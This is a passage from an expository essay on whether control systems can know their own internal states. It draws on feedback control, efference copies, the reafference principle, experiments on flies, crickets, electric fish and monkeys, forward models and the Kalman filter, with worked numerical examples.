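# Can a control system know its own internal states? Efference copies, forward models and introspection

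## Control systems, internal states and two kinds of access

A control system acts to bring some quantity to a goal value. A thermostat and a boiler hold a room at 20 °C, and a nervous system brings a hand to a cup. Many control systems, in animals and in machines, keep an internal copy of the commands they issue, which physiologists call an efference copy. This copy often feeds a forward model, which predicts what the commands will do. A system built this way seems to have information about itself. Control engineering, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind all bear on whether that information ever amounts to knowledge of its own internal states, of the kind people claim when they introspect. Researchers now also ask this question about language models.

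### An arm reaching for a cup

A control system consists of a controller and a plant, the engineering term for the thing being controlled. When a person reaches for a cup, the plant is the arm and the controller is the set of circuits in the brain and spinal cord that drive it. The controller's output is a command, in this case a pattern of nerve impulses to the muscles.

The state of a system is the set of values that, together with future inputs, fixes how it will behave. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, an engineering textbook, illustrate the idea with the planets: anyone who has their present positions and velocities can predict their motion and needs no older observations. For an arm the state is roughly the angles of the joints and the speeds at which they are turning. In steps of time, the textbook's general model is

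x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),  y(k) = h(x(k), u(k)),

where x is the state, u the command and y whatever the sensors measure. The controller receives y and has to make do without x. Stretch receptors in the muscles, for instance, send a mixed signal that depends on a muscle's length and also on how fast the length is changing, so the nervous system still has to work out the angle of the elbow, as *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* points out.

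Åström and Murray use "feedback" for any case in which two systems influence each other. In arm movement, for example, a command moves the arm, the eyes and muscle receptors send back signals about the movement, and the next command depends on those signals. A feedback controller repeatedly senses the plant (the system it controls), compares the result with the goal and computes a correction.

### Delay, and two kinds of internal model

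Biological feedback arrives late. Nerve conduction alone takes from about 10 ms in a shrew to about 100 ms in an elephant, according to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*. *Disruption of State Estimation* puts the delay in using vision to correct a human movement at about 100 to 300 ms. In that time, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 10 to 30 cm, which may be the whole distance to a cup it is reaching for.

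*Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020) reviews the misjudged movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum. It describes how a controller that relied only on late signals would keep pushing the hand after it had reached the target, because the signals would still place it short. The hand would overshoot, the controller would pull it back, and the correction would overshoot too.

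A toy calculation shows the effect. The cup is 30 cm from the hand, and vision lags by 200 ms. Every 100 ms the controller commands a movement of half the distance that seems to remain, and the hand carries out each command exactly. Positions are in centimetres from the hand's starting point.

| Time (ms) | Position according to vision | Hand, steered by vision alone | Hand, steered with a forward model |
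|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 200 | 0 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 300 | 15 | 45 | 26.3 |
| 400 | 30 | 52.5 | 28.1 |
| 500 | 45 | 52.5 | 29.1 |
| 600 | 52.5 | 45 | 29.5 |
| 700 | 52.5 | 33.8 | 29.8 |
| 800 | 45 | 22.5 | 29.9 |

The second column shows the hand's position when the controller uses only delayed vision. The hand reaches the cup after 200 ms, continues to 52.5 cm, and then swings back past the cup to the near side. In the last column, the controller has the same delayed vision but also keeps copies of its recent commands. At 200 ms, vision still shows the hand at the start, but the controller has issued two commands since the hand was there, for 15 cm and 7.5 cm. Adding them gives 22.5 cm, which is the hand's actual position. The hand then closes on the cup without overshooting, just as it would if vision had no lag.

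That addition is a very simple forward model. In *Forward models for physiological motor control*, Miall and Wolpert define a forward model as one that uses the current state of the motor system and the motor command to predict the next state. A real arm needs more than addition, because the same muscle force moves a bent arm and an outstretched one differently. In *Internal models in the cerebellum*, Wolpert, Miall and Kawato describe a fuller arrangement, in which one model predicts the arm's next state and another predicts the sensory signals that should follow, allowing for their delay. Sensory input caused by a system's own action is called reafference. The system compares the predicted input with the input that arrives, and uses the difference to correct the movement and keep the models accurate.

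An inverse model works in the opposite direction, starting from a desired change of state and finding the command that would produce it. In the toy case this is trivial, because moving 30 cm takes a command of 30 cm. For a real arm it means turning a planned path into muscle forces. Cabaraux and colleagues treat both kinds of model as remedies for delay. An inverse model lets the controller issue commands from the plan without waiting for the senses, while a forward model lets it keep using feedback, but with a predicted position in place of the delayed one. The debate about self-knowledge concentrates on the forward model because, of the two models, only that one produces an estimate of what the arm is doing.

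### The state of the plant and the state of the controller

"Its own internal state" can mean two things. It can mean the state of the body or machine under control, or the state of the controller itself. Åström and Murray's cruise control keeps the two apart in its equations. In their simplified model the plant has a single state, the car's speed v. The controller has a state of its own, z, which accumulates the error between the set speed v_r and the actual speed:

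dz/dt = v_r − v,  u = k_p(v_r − v) + k_i z.

Here u is the throttle setting, and k_p and k_i are constants, 0.5 and 0.1 in their example. On a level road, with the car at its set speed, the error is zero and the throttle is at 0.17 of its range, so z must be 1.7. The car then meets a slope of 4 degrees. The throttle opens almost fully, the speed drops by less than 1 m/s, and after about 20 seconds the car is back at its set speed. The error is zero again, but the car now needs more throttle, and z has grown to supply it. Because the speed is the same as it was on the level road, nobody could tell from the speedometer that the controller's state has changed.

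For the reaching arm, the plant's state is again the joint angles and their speeds. The controller's state includes which cup is the goal, the record of recent commands, the current estimate of where the hand is, and the weight given to vision in that estimate. The arm is a plant for the neural controller in the same sense that the car is for the cruise computer, but the distinction is easy to miss in people because a person's arm is part of the person.

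Efference copies are hard to place in this distinction because the copy records something the controller produced, while a forward model uses it to estimate something about the plant. Suppose someone straps the hand to the table without warning, so that it stays still when the controller sends a command to move it. The efference copy is still a correct record of the command, but the forward model's estimate of the hand's position is wrong until sensory feedback corrects it. A system could therefore have accurate information about its commands and inaccurate information about its limbs, or the reverse.

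### Informational access and introspective access

A system has **informational access** to one of its own states when some process in the system receives and can use a signal that carries information about that state. A signal carries information about a state if it varies with the state and so is at least a partial guide to it. For example, a car's engine block warms up under load, so its temperature carries information about how hard the engine has been working. If no part of the car measures the temperature, the car has no access to that information, even if an engineer gains access by attaching a thermometer.

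The definition of informational access is easy to meet. In the cruise control, the throttle receives a signal that depends on z, which strictly counts as access to a controller state. Asking whether a control system has informational access to any of its states is therefore seldom informative. It is better to ask which states the signals carry information about, how accurate the signals are, and which processes can use them.

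**Introspective access** is informational access that meets two further conditions. The system represents the state as its own, and it can use that representation widely, for example in a report. The first condition excludes signals that merely vary with an inner state, and the second excludes signals that only one control loop can use.

Philosophers disagree about what introspection is, and some set the conditions lower. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) offer a working definition on which a cognitive system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it acts. They too assume that the information is available throughout the system, but they don't require the system to represent the states as mental. The definition still excludes some self-knowledge. For example,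 a scientist who learns about her own mind from a brain scan is not introspecting on their account, because with present technology she usually couldn't use the scan to guide what she is doing at the time.

### Correcting, recognising and reporting

A system that can use information about itself for one purpose may be unable to use it for another. Suppose a person's hand drifts to the left as she reaches for a blue cup. To correct the movement, the controller needs the size and direction of the error, but not its cause. Now suppose the cup shifts as her fingers arrive. To tell whether her fingers pushed it or someone knocked the table, the system has to sort its sensory input by cause, which it can do using a prediction of what its own command should bring about. Finally, suppose someone asks her what she was doing. To answer that she was reaching for the blue cup, she needs the information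 to reach the processes that produce speech, in a form they can use.

A simple thermostat only corrects errors. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches its target, because the heater and the sensor lag. The thermostat has informational access to a plant state, the room's temperature. But it can't distinguish its own effects from the weather's, because the sensor gives the same reading whether the heater or the afternoon sun warmed the room, and the thermostat responds in the same way.

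The textbook's cruise control does not predict the car's speed, but an engineer could add a forward model that does. It would use the present speed and the throttle command to calculate the net force on the car, and from that the speed one second ahead. If the model assumes a level road, an uphill slope of 4 degrees will make its prediction about 0.7 m/s too high, because gravity slows the car by that much each second. The gap between predicted and measured speed lets the system distinguish the hill's effect from the throttle's. This is a thin sort of recognition, and it depends on the model's accuracy, because a misfiring engine would leave a similar gap and the system could not tell the two apart. The engineer could also wire z to a display on the dashboard. The driver could then read the controller's state, but nothing else in the system could use the number, and nothing in the computer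 would represent it as a fact about the computer. The display therefore meets neither condition for introspective access.

A driver might say "I was about to turn left" when the wheels are straight and the car has not moved across the lane. She is describing a plan, which is a state of the controller rather than the plant, and attributing it to herself. She can also use this information to cancel the indicator, warn her passenger, or remember later that she nearly took the wrong road. If her report comes from the plan itself, she has introspective access to the plan. But she could instead have inferred it from the blinking indicator, the car's position in the left-hand lane, and the fact that her home is on the left. A passenger could have used the same facts to say "you were about to turn left" with equal confidence. The wording of a report therefore does not show whether it came from introspection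 or inference.

The example raises a further difficulty for explaining introspection through efference copies. The driver was only *about* to turn. If her nervous system had not yet issued the command, there was no command to copy, so she must have known her plan in some other way.

### A weak question and a strong one

The weak form of the question is whether keeping efference copies and running a forward model gives a control system informational access to its own states, and if so, to which ones. The answer may well differ for the position of the hand, the command that moved it and the plan behind that command. Researchers can measure how good the information is for each.

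The strong form of the question is whether the same arrangement gives the system introspective access, particularly to states of the controller. Defending a "yes" would require showing that the system represents a command or a plan as its own, and that this representation is available outside the loop that steers the movement. Introspective access is a kind of informational access, so a system that has introspective access to a state must also have informational access to it. The reverse does not hold, because a system might use signals about its own commands with great precision and have no introspective access to any of them. People might also introspect their plans through a process that doesn't involve efference copies or forward models. The strong claim would then be false of forward models even though human introspection is real.

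## Efference copies: how a nervous system keeps track of its own commands

Receptors respond to changes in what reaches them, whatever the cause. When a person glances across a room, the image sweeps over the retina much as it would if the room had moved and the eyes had stayed still. Retinal cells respond alike in both cases, yet the room seems to stay where it is. According to *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect*, people make about three of these quick eye movements, called saccades, every waking second, so the ambiguity arises almost constantly.

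The shift of the image during a saccade is an example of reafference, which is sensory input caused by the system's own movement. Input caused by outside events is called exafference. A nervous system needs more information than the receptors supply to distinguish the two. An efference copy can provide this information because the command to move the eyes exists before the image shifts.

The same ambiguity affects reflexes. Many animals have an optomotor reflex, which turns the eyes or body along with the surroundings. If the scene slides to the right, the animal turns right until the image is steady. But a voluntary turn to the left also makes the scene slide to the right, so the reflex should immediately turn the animal back. Powers's *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* describes a similar puzzle that the German physiologist Erich von Holst found in the posture of fish. A fish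 could hold itself vertically or on its side, and when something pushed it out of that posture, its reflexes returned it there instead of to its normal posture.

### Outflow and inflow

In 1866 Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people sense the position of their eyes through the commands sent to the eye muscles. Some of the evidence came from patients with paralysed eye muscles, who saw the whole scene jump to the right when they tried to look right. On Helmholtz's theory, they saw this jump because the command went out as usual, but the eye did not move and the image stayed in place on the retina. If the eye had turned, the image could have stayed in place only if the scene had moved with it.

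Charles Sherrington rejected this "outflow" theory in the early twentieth century in favour of "inflow", the theory that we know eye position only through signals that come back from the muscles. According to the psychologist Edwin Boring, quoted in Ross's history of the dispute, *Sensations of Innervation*, Sherrington's side prevailed because nobody knew of any connection from the brain's motor centres to its sensory centres, which left only a loop out through the muscles and back through the senses.

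Later experiments did not fully support either theory. When two groups used the drug curare to paralyse the eye muscles completely, their subjects saw no illusory movement and knew that they could not move their eyes. The paralysis in the earlier cases may have been incomplete. Skavenski gently rotated people's eyes with contact lenses on a 3 cm stalk and found that they had an imprecise sense of where their eyes were pointing. Since no command had been sent, this information must have come from the periphery. Ross concludes that commands and incoming signals both contribute. The two are hard to separate because outgoing nerve signals adjust the sensitivity of the stretch receptors in the muscles.

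Ross also describes how the research question changed. In the nineteenth century, many researchers asked whether sending a command produces its own conscious sensation, which is close to a question about introspective access. People's introspective reports disagreed too much to settle it. Later researchers asked whether the nervous system uses information about commands separately from information from the senses, which is a question about informational access.

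### Subtracting the expected input

In *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"), von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) returned to the outgoing command and asked what happens to the sensory input caused by the resulting movement. Physiologists who studied reflexes had usually started with a stimulus and asked what movement it produced.

In their model a higher centre issues a command, which travels down to the muscles. At a lower centre the command leaves behind a copy of itself. The muscles move the body, and the movement changes what the receptors pick up. This reafference travels back to the lower centre, mixed with any exafference, and meets the copy there. The copy cancels the part of the input that the movement caused. Whatever remains passes up to higher centres as a sign of an outside event, and it can also set off reflexes:

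remainder = actual input − input expected from the command.

Suppose a fly stands inside a drum with vertical stripes on its inner wall. In the table, image motion to the right is positive and is given in degrees per second.

| Situation | Actual image motion | Expected from the command | Remainder | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly turns left at 50, drum still | +50 | +50 | 0 | None |
| Fly stands still, drum turns right at 20 | +20 | 0 | +20 | Turns the fly right, with the drum |
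| Fly turns left at 50, drum turns right at 20 | +70 | +50 | +20 | Responds to the drum's motion only |
| Fly turns left at 50 with its head upside down, drum still | −50 | +50 | −100 | Turns the fly further left |

In the first row, the fly can turn freely because subtraction leaves no signal to trigger the reflex. Subtraction is more useful than switching the reflex off because the fly stays sensitive to the drum during its own turn, as the third row shows.

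The model also accounts for a report from patients with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that weakens the signals from the muscles. When these patients press a hand against a wall, they feel the wall give way slightly. The command to press produces less feedback than it normally would, and a wall that moved back would cause the same shortfall.

Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, points out that the model omits a conversion step. A command for an eye movement specifies contractions in at least three pairs of muscles, while the retina sends signals about an image. These are different kinds of quantity, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. A forward model must first convert the copy into the sensory input that the movement should produce. The figure of +50 in the table already assumes that conversion.

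### The fly with its head turned round

The last row of the table describes an experiment that von Holst and Mittelstaedt performed on the fly *Eristalis*, which follows a rotating striped drum closely but turns freely by itself when the drum is still. They twisted the fly's head through 180 degrees about the long axis of the body and held it there with wax. The fly's view was now upside down, so a turn to the left made the image slide to the left. Once the fly began to turn, it circled continuously. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* adds that the flies circled in either direction, apparently at random, and moved almost normally in the dark, so the circling depended on vision.

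If the nervous system switched off the optomotor reflex during a voluntary turn, turning the fly's head round should have made no difference. The fly would have turned and stopped, as it did in the dark. On the copy model, the expected and actual image motions add together instead of cancelling, and the reflex pushes the fly further in the direction it is already turning. That extra turning produces more image motion, so the circling continues. In *A History of Corollary Discharge*, Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) give this as the reason the result rules out simple inhibition.

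It does not rule out every alternative to a copy. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, report that Mittelstaedt himself saw this a year later. He pointed out that the fly's behaviour would follow if its own drive to turn were merely added to an optomotor reflex that never switches off. A simple calculation shows how. Let c be the fly's own drive to turn, r the rate at which it actually turns, and g the strength of the reflex. In a normal fly the reflex opposes the turn:

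r = c − g r, so r = c/(1 + g).

With a drive of 250 degrees per second and a reflex gain of g = 4, the fly turns at 50 degrees per second, so the reflex slows the turn but doesn't prevent it. Rotating the fly's head by 180 degrees reverses the sign of the reflex, which now adds four degrees per second for every degree per second of turning. The turn speeds up until the muscles reach their limit, so the fly circles even without an efference copy.

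Heisenberg and Wolf found a way to distinguish the three explanations. They glued fruit flies to a meter that measured how hard each fly was trying to turn, and surrounded the fly with a panorama that a motor could rotate. Because the fly could not turn, the experimenters controlled what it saw when it tried. The flies made bursts of turning effort that lasted about half a second. During a burst, a fly ignored movement of the panorama in the direction that its own turn would have caused, but reacted quickly and strongly to movement in the opposite direction. If vision had been switched off during the burst, the fly would have ignored movement in both directions, and if the reflex had always been on, it would have responded to both.

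So some signal in the fly varies with the direction of the intended turn and affects how it responds to what it sees. Blocking all image motion in one direction would look the same, so the result does not show that the fly subtracts an exact amount. Recordings from single cells come closer to showing this. In an abstract for the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016), Kim, Fenk and colleagues describe recordings from nine types of motion-sensitive neuron in flying fruit flies. During rapid spontaneous turns, these cells receive an input linked to the movement, and its size differs from cell to cell. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, summarise the finding as a cancelling signal that scales with the image motion each cell would be expected to receive during the turn. They add that later recordings found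 no such cancellation when the fly was correcting for an outside disturbance. That fits the purpose of the reflex, which relies on the visual effects of a correction to stop at the right time. It is still unknown where in the fly's nervous system the cancelling signal originates.

### Sperry's fish

Roger Sperry reached much the same idea independently in the United States, also in 1950. He rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil. The fish circled, as the flies had. Sperry then removed parts of the balance organs and the brain in turn. The circling stopped only when he destroyed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. He proposed that signals from the eye meet signals about the movement in the tectum. The surgery located the reflex, but Mittelstaedt's alternative fits the fish as well as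 the flies, because rotating the eye also reverses the sign of the reflex.

Sperry called the movement signal a "corollary discharge". Many researchers use this term interchangeably with "efference copy", but Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for a signal that subtracts expected input. In the broader usage, the term also covers a copy of a motor command that completely blocks a sensory response or strengthens it.

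### Copies in identified circuits

A change in sensory processing during movement does not by itself show that a copy exists, because the movement also stimulates receptors. In crayfish, Wiersma and Yamaguchi found visual neurons that stopped responding both when the animal moved its eyes and when an experimenter moved them. There was no command in the second case, so sensory feedback must have silenced the neurons. Physiologists can test for a copy by blocking the movement while the command continues. If the sensory neurons still change in step with the command, feedback from the movement cannot be responsible.

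Poulet and Hedwig studied how field crickets hear while singing. A male sings by rubbing his forewings together, at more than 100 decibels at the source, and his ears are on his front legs. Continuous exposure to that noise could leave him temporarily deaf to other sounds. They recorded from auditory neurons while the cricket sang and found that the neurons fired less than when a resting cricket heard 100-decibel sounds. Next they removed one forewing, so that the cricket made the singing movements silently. The auditory neurons still received bursts of inhibition in time with the wing movements. Finally they cut the nerves to and from the body, sparing only the auditory nerves. Signals for singing continued in the stump of the wing nerve, and the inhibition continued in time with them.

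They later traced the inhibition to a single type of neuron with its input branches in the same part of the nervous system as the wing motor neurons. When they activated it, the auditory neurons fell quiet, and when they silenced it, the inhibition during singing disappeared. The neuron takes no part in producing the song. It signals the timing of each wing stroke to the auditory pathway, blocking hearing during the stroke and restoring it in between. No evidence suggests that it also signals the stroke's force or path, which the auditory pathway does not need.

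African mormyrid fish send copies of one command to several places, where the copies have different effects. A mormyrid emits brief electric pulses from an organ near its tail, and each command from the brain produces exactly one pulse. Experimenters can paralyse the fish with curare, which stops the pulses, and still record the commands with an electrode beside the tail. They can then deliver an artificial pulse at any time after a command.

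The fish uses its electric sense in three ways, each with its own receptors. It listens for pulses from other fish, and its own pulses are noise in this task. A copy of the command inhibits the first relay in that pathway, so later stages do not respond to an artificial pulse delivered just after a command. The fish also senses nearby objects by how they distort its own pulses. In this second pathway, the copy strengthens responses between 6 and 11 milliseconds after the command begins.

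The third pathway detects the weak electric fields of prey. The fish's own pulse disturbs the pathway's receptors for about 100 milliseconds, and inhibition for that long would hide too much of the prey's signal. Curtis Bell found that the pathway instead uses a copy of the command to cancel only the expected disturbance. After he had paired an artificial pulse with the command for several minutes, neurons in the pathway almost stopped responding to the pulse. When he omitted the pulse, the command alone produced a response that resembled the original response inverted. The fish had learned to predict the pulse's effect and subtract it, and this prediction adapts to experience.

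All three effects start from the same command centre. The copy carries only the timing of the command, but this fish's pulses vary so little that timing is nearly all the command contains. The circuits that receive the copy determine whether it blocks, strengthens or cancels the sensory signal.

Eye movements vary, so a copy that carried only their timing would be of limited use. Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz studied a pathway in macaque monkeys that runs from the superior colliculus, a midbrain centre for eye movements, through the thalamus to the frontal eye field, an area of cortex involved in vision and gaze control. A neuron in the frontal eye field responds to light in one region of the visual field, called its receptive field. Just before a saccade, a rapid eye movement, some of these neurons begin to respond to light in the place where their receptive field will be after the movement.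 For example, such a neuron might normally respond to light 5 degrees to the right of where the monkey is looking. If the monkey is about to look 10 degrees higher, the neuron starts to respond to light 5 degrees to the right and 10 degrees up from the current line of sight.

To pick out that place, the neuron needs input that depends on both the direction and the length of the coming saccade. When Sommer and Wurtz inactivated the relay in the thalamus, the shift became much weaker, and the neurons stayed mostly sensitive to the old place until the eye had moved. The copy in this pathway therefore carries the direction and length of the movement, but not the detailed signals to the eye muscles, which arise further down. The pathway also helps monkeys plan the next eye movement before the current one has finished, so more than one process can use the information. The cricket's copy, as far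 as anyone knows, only protects its hearing.

### Whether ordinary feedback would be enough

William Powers, who applied control theory to behaviour, argued that von Holst had nearly invented the negative feedback controller but had wired it wrongly. In von Holst's diagram the remainder travels up to higher centres, whereas Powers sends it down to the muscles as an error signal, like the one in a cruise control. The descending command then serves as a reference, the value the system tries to reach, and goes only to the comparator, so there is no efference copy.

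On this view, the conflict between reflex and voluntary movement disappears. To turn left at 50 degrees per second, a fly sets its reference to 50. At first it is not turning, so the error is 50, which drives the muscles. The error shrinks as the fly approaches the right speed. The reflex produces the turn instead of opposing it. Von Holst's fish are also easy to explain. A fish that swims on its side has a different reference for its posture and corrects any departure from it.

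Powers's redesign works, and it uses fewer parts. Its weakness is delay, because the error drives the whole movement and the error always arrives late. Campbell and colleagues measured the cost in simulations. They compared pure feedback with a controller of the kind they think insects have, in which one pathway sends the full command for an intended movement and another cancels the sensory input that should follow. A feedback loop deals with anything left over. Let P describe how the plant responds to commands and H how the sensors respond to the plant, delays included. C₁ is the feedback controller, C₂ the pathway that issues the command for an intended movement, and F the forward model. The ratio of the actual state x to the desired state x₀ is then

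pure feedback: x/x₀ = C₁P/(1 + HC₁P)

with a copy: x/x₀ = (C₂P + FC₁P)/(1 + HC₁P).

An accurate forward model must predict the sensors' output when the command acts on the plant, so F = C₂PH. Substituting this into the second line makes the numerator C₂P(1 + HC₁P), and the expression reduces to C₂P. This no longer contains H, so slow sensors no longer slow an intended movement.

The team tested pure feedback, a controller with an efference copy, and a Smith predictor, which is a standard engineering remedy for delay, on 36 simulated systems with sensor delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds. They kept the peak effort of the first two about equal and left out three cases that pure feedback could not stabilise. As the delay grew, pure feedback's average time to settle within 2% of the goal rose from 0.79 to 1.00 and then 1.18 seconds. The Smith predictor averaged 0.84 seconds, and the controller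 with an efference copy averaged 0.20 seconds.

The speed advantage applies only to movements the system intends. All three controllers handle outside disturbances equally well if they share the same feedback component, because none can respond to a gust of wind before sensing it. Errors in the forward model can also leave the copy-based controller slightly off its goal when the sensors respond mainly to change, as many biological sensors do. Another benefit of cancelling the effects of the system's own movements is that it keeps sensory neurons sensitive. A fly's motion-sensitive neurons have a limited signal range, and without cancellation its own turns would push them near their limit, leaving them less sensitive to a gust at that moment.

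Good performance does not show that animals use this design. Campbell and colleagues list five other arrangements that track an intended movement equally well in theory, including one that does not cancel sensory input. They rule out three because recordings from flies show cancellation in the visual neurons. Heisenberg and Wolf's results are also some evidence against pure visual feedback. A fly on the meter never turns, so if it used only visual feedback, its error should persist and keep driving the muscles, yet each burst of effort ended after about half a second. Powers could answer that the reference itself is brief. Feedback of some kind clearly matters, since the bursts lasted three to four times as long as turns by flies that were free to rotate.

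In the design that Campbell and colleagues prefer, the forward model starts from the desired change of state and not from the command to the muscles, which they say departs from the original meaning of "efference copy". In one of the equally good alternatives, the prediction does start from the command. If their preferred design is right, the cancelling signal in a fly carries information about what the fly is set to do, which is a different state of the controller from the command that carries it out.

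### Reference positions and predicted sensations

Anatol Feldman raises a different objection in *Active sensing without efference copy* (2016). He denies that the brain computes muscle commands in advance, so there would be no such command to copy. On his theory of referent control, the brain specifies a position at which the muscles begin to act, and their activity then depends on how far the body is from that position. If the reference for the elbow is 90 degrees and a weight holds the arm at 95, the muscles pull against the weight. To move the arm, the brain shifts the reference. The brain also uses the reference to perceive the arm's position, adding the 5-degree deviation signalled by receptors to the reference of 90 degrees to get 95.

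*Understanding and Synergy* presents his argument against the copy using the example of relaxed muscles. A person moves her arm to a new position and lets it rest there. The signal from the spinal cord to her muscles is zero both before and after the movement, so a copy of it is the same in both positions, but the signals from her joints and muscles have changed. A system that relied on the copy would predict no change, treat the difference as an outside disturbance and resist the new posture.

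The argument works against a nervous system that compares the present input only with a copy of the present signal to the muscles, as von Holst and Mittelstaedt first described it. It is much weaker against a forward model that keeps a running estimate. In the earlier example of reaching for a cup, the controller added up its recent commands, and the total stayed at 30 cm after the commands stopped. Copies can also come from higher in the motor system, as they do in the monkey. Latash (2021), in *Efference copy in kinesthetic perception*, works within Feldman's general approach, keeps the term "efference copy" and asks what is being copied. If it is the reference position, the brain still uses an internally generated signal to interpret its senses. The dispute is over the content of that signal, which in this case is information about where the arm is meant to be.

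Active inference also does without motor commands, but it replaces them with predictions. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to make the predictions come true. *Action Prevents Error* (Vance 2017) describes the theory's account of motor control as a hierarchy in which each layer sends predictions to the layer below. To lift an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a lifted arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. The descending signal already describes expected sensations, so it doesn't need the kind of conversion Hoffmann asked for. Some supporters of the theory conclude that people and other animals neither have nor need explicit information about their motor signals.

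*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tests part of that conclusion in simulation, comparing two kinds of artificial agent in two navigation tasks on a simple grid. Both kinds have to learn from observation how their actions change their position. An action-aware agent has a record of every action it has taken, as if it had an efference copy, and only needs to plan ahead. An action-unaware agent has no such record, so it has to work out which sequence of actions best explains its observations so far, and then decide whether to continue with that sequence. The unaware agents performed comparably to the aware ones, despite what the paper calls a severe disadvantage.

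A small example shows where the disadvantage comes from. Suppose an agent can either step right or stay, the two are equally likely beforehand, and the floor is slippery, so that one step in ten fails. The agent finds itself in the same square as before. If it has no record of its action, the probability that it tried to step right is

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

If it did try, then unlike an aware agent, it will probably reach the wrong conclusion about its own action, and it will also miss evidence that the floor is slippery.

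The simulations show that an agent can navigate a simple world without an efference copy. This doesn't establish that animals manage without one, and crickets and electric fish clearly use them. An action-unaware agent has to infer its actions from their effects, and an observer who saw the same squares and had the same model of the grid could infer them equally well. An efference copy comes from the command itself, so it is available before the effects occur and even when the action fails, as with the strapped-down hand.

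## Forward models: estimating one's own state from commands and senses

Estimating where a limb is takes more than a copy of the command, because muscles never carry out a command exactly. Sensors can show the result, but their signals are noisy and late. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a method for combining these two sources of information, now called the Kalman filter. Neuroscientists later used it as a model of how the brain might keep track of the body.

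The filter applies to linear systems with noise. For a single quantity, such as the position of a hand along a line, the equations are

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + w(k),  y(k) = c x(k) + v(k).

As before, x is the true state, u the command and y the sensor reading. The constant a describes how the position carries over from one step to the next, b how strongly a command moves the hand, and c how the sensor responds to position. The process noise w covers everything else that moves the hand, such as tremor, and v is the sensor's noise. Both average zero, and their variances are q and r. Variance is the average squared error, so a variance of 4 corresponds to a typical error of about 2 cm. For a system with several states, the letters stand for matrices and the equations keep their form.

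At every step the filter holds an estimate m of the position and a variance p, which is the squared error to expect in m. The first step is to predict:

m⁻ = a m + b u,  p⁻ = a² p + q.

The equation for m⁻ is a forward model whose inputs are the old estimate and a copy of the command. The uncertainty grows by q because the hand may not have gone exactly where the command sent it.

The second step is to correct the prediction when a reading arrives:

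K = c p⁻/(c² p⁻ + r),  m(new) = m⁻ + K(y − c m⁻),  p(new) = (1 − cK) p⁻.

The term in brackets in the middle equation is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves in response. K is large when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is good, so the estimate follows the sensor, and small when the sensor is poor, so the estimate stays near the prediction. When the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

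### What the copy is worth

Suppose a, b and c all equal 1, the old estimate is 10 cm with a variance of 3, and the controller commands a movement of +5 cm. The process noise has a variance of 1, so the prediction is 15 cm with a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. The sensor then reads 18 cm, with a variance of 4. The gain is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the new estimate is 16.5 cm, halfway between the prediction and the reading.

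Suppose the estimator gets no copy of the command and can use only the mean and variance of the controller's commands, which are 0 and 12. The predicted position stays at 10 cm, with a variance of 3 + 12 + 1 = 16.

| | With the efference copy | Command unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction (cm) | 15 | 10 |
| Variance of the prediction | 4 | 16 |
| Gain K | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Estimate after the reading (cm) | 16.5 | 16.4 |
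| Variance of the estimate | 2 | 3.2 |

The copy makes the estimate less variable, although with these numbers the two estimates happen to differ by only a millimetre. Without the copy, the system would need a sensor with a variance of about 2.3 instead of 4 to do equally well. The copy also makes the estimate less dependent on the sensor. An error of 1 cm in the reading shifts the estimate by 0.5 cm with the copy and by 0.8 cm without it. The copy helps most before the reading arrives, when the typical error is 2 cm with the copy and 4 cm without it.

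The copy can also make the estimate worse, as with the hand strapped to the table. If the hand stays at 10 cm and the sensor correctly reads 10 cm, the filter with the copy predicts 15 cm and estimates 12.5 cm, while the filter without the copy correctly estimates 10 cm.

The variance p is stored in the controller and measures the uncertainty of the controller's own estimate, so a filter has informational access to one of its controller states. However, p is calculated from the assumed noise levels, not the readings. If the sensor had read 40 instead of 18, p would still have been 2. With the strapped hand, the estimate is wrong by 2.5 cm, while p implies a typical error of 1.4 cm. The filter's measure of its own reliability is only as good as its designer's assumptions, unless another process compares the prediction errors with the errors expected from p.

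### A hand in the dark

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested whether people keep track of their hands in a similar way. Participants looked at one hand, moved it in the dark, and then indicated where they thought it had ended up. The movements lasted up to about 2.5 seconds, and in some trials a motor pushed the hand along or resisted it.

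People overestimated how far the hand had travelled. The overestimate grew to about 0.9 cm over the first second and then slowly shrank. The variance of their answers also grew for about a second, but then levelled off. An assisting force increased the overestimate and a resisting force reduced it.

A Kalman filter would produce this levelling-off. The table uses the noise levels from the example above and starts with a variance of zero, because the participant has just seen the hand.

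| Step | Variance, commands only | Variance, commands and senses | Gain K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.51 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.56 | 0.39 |

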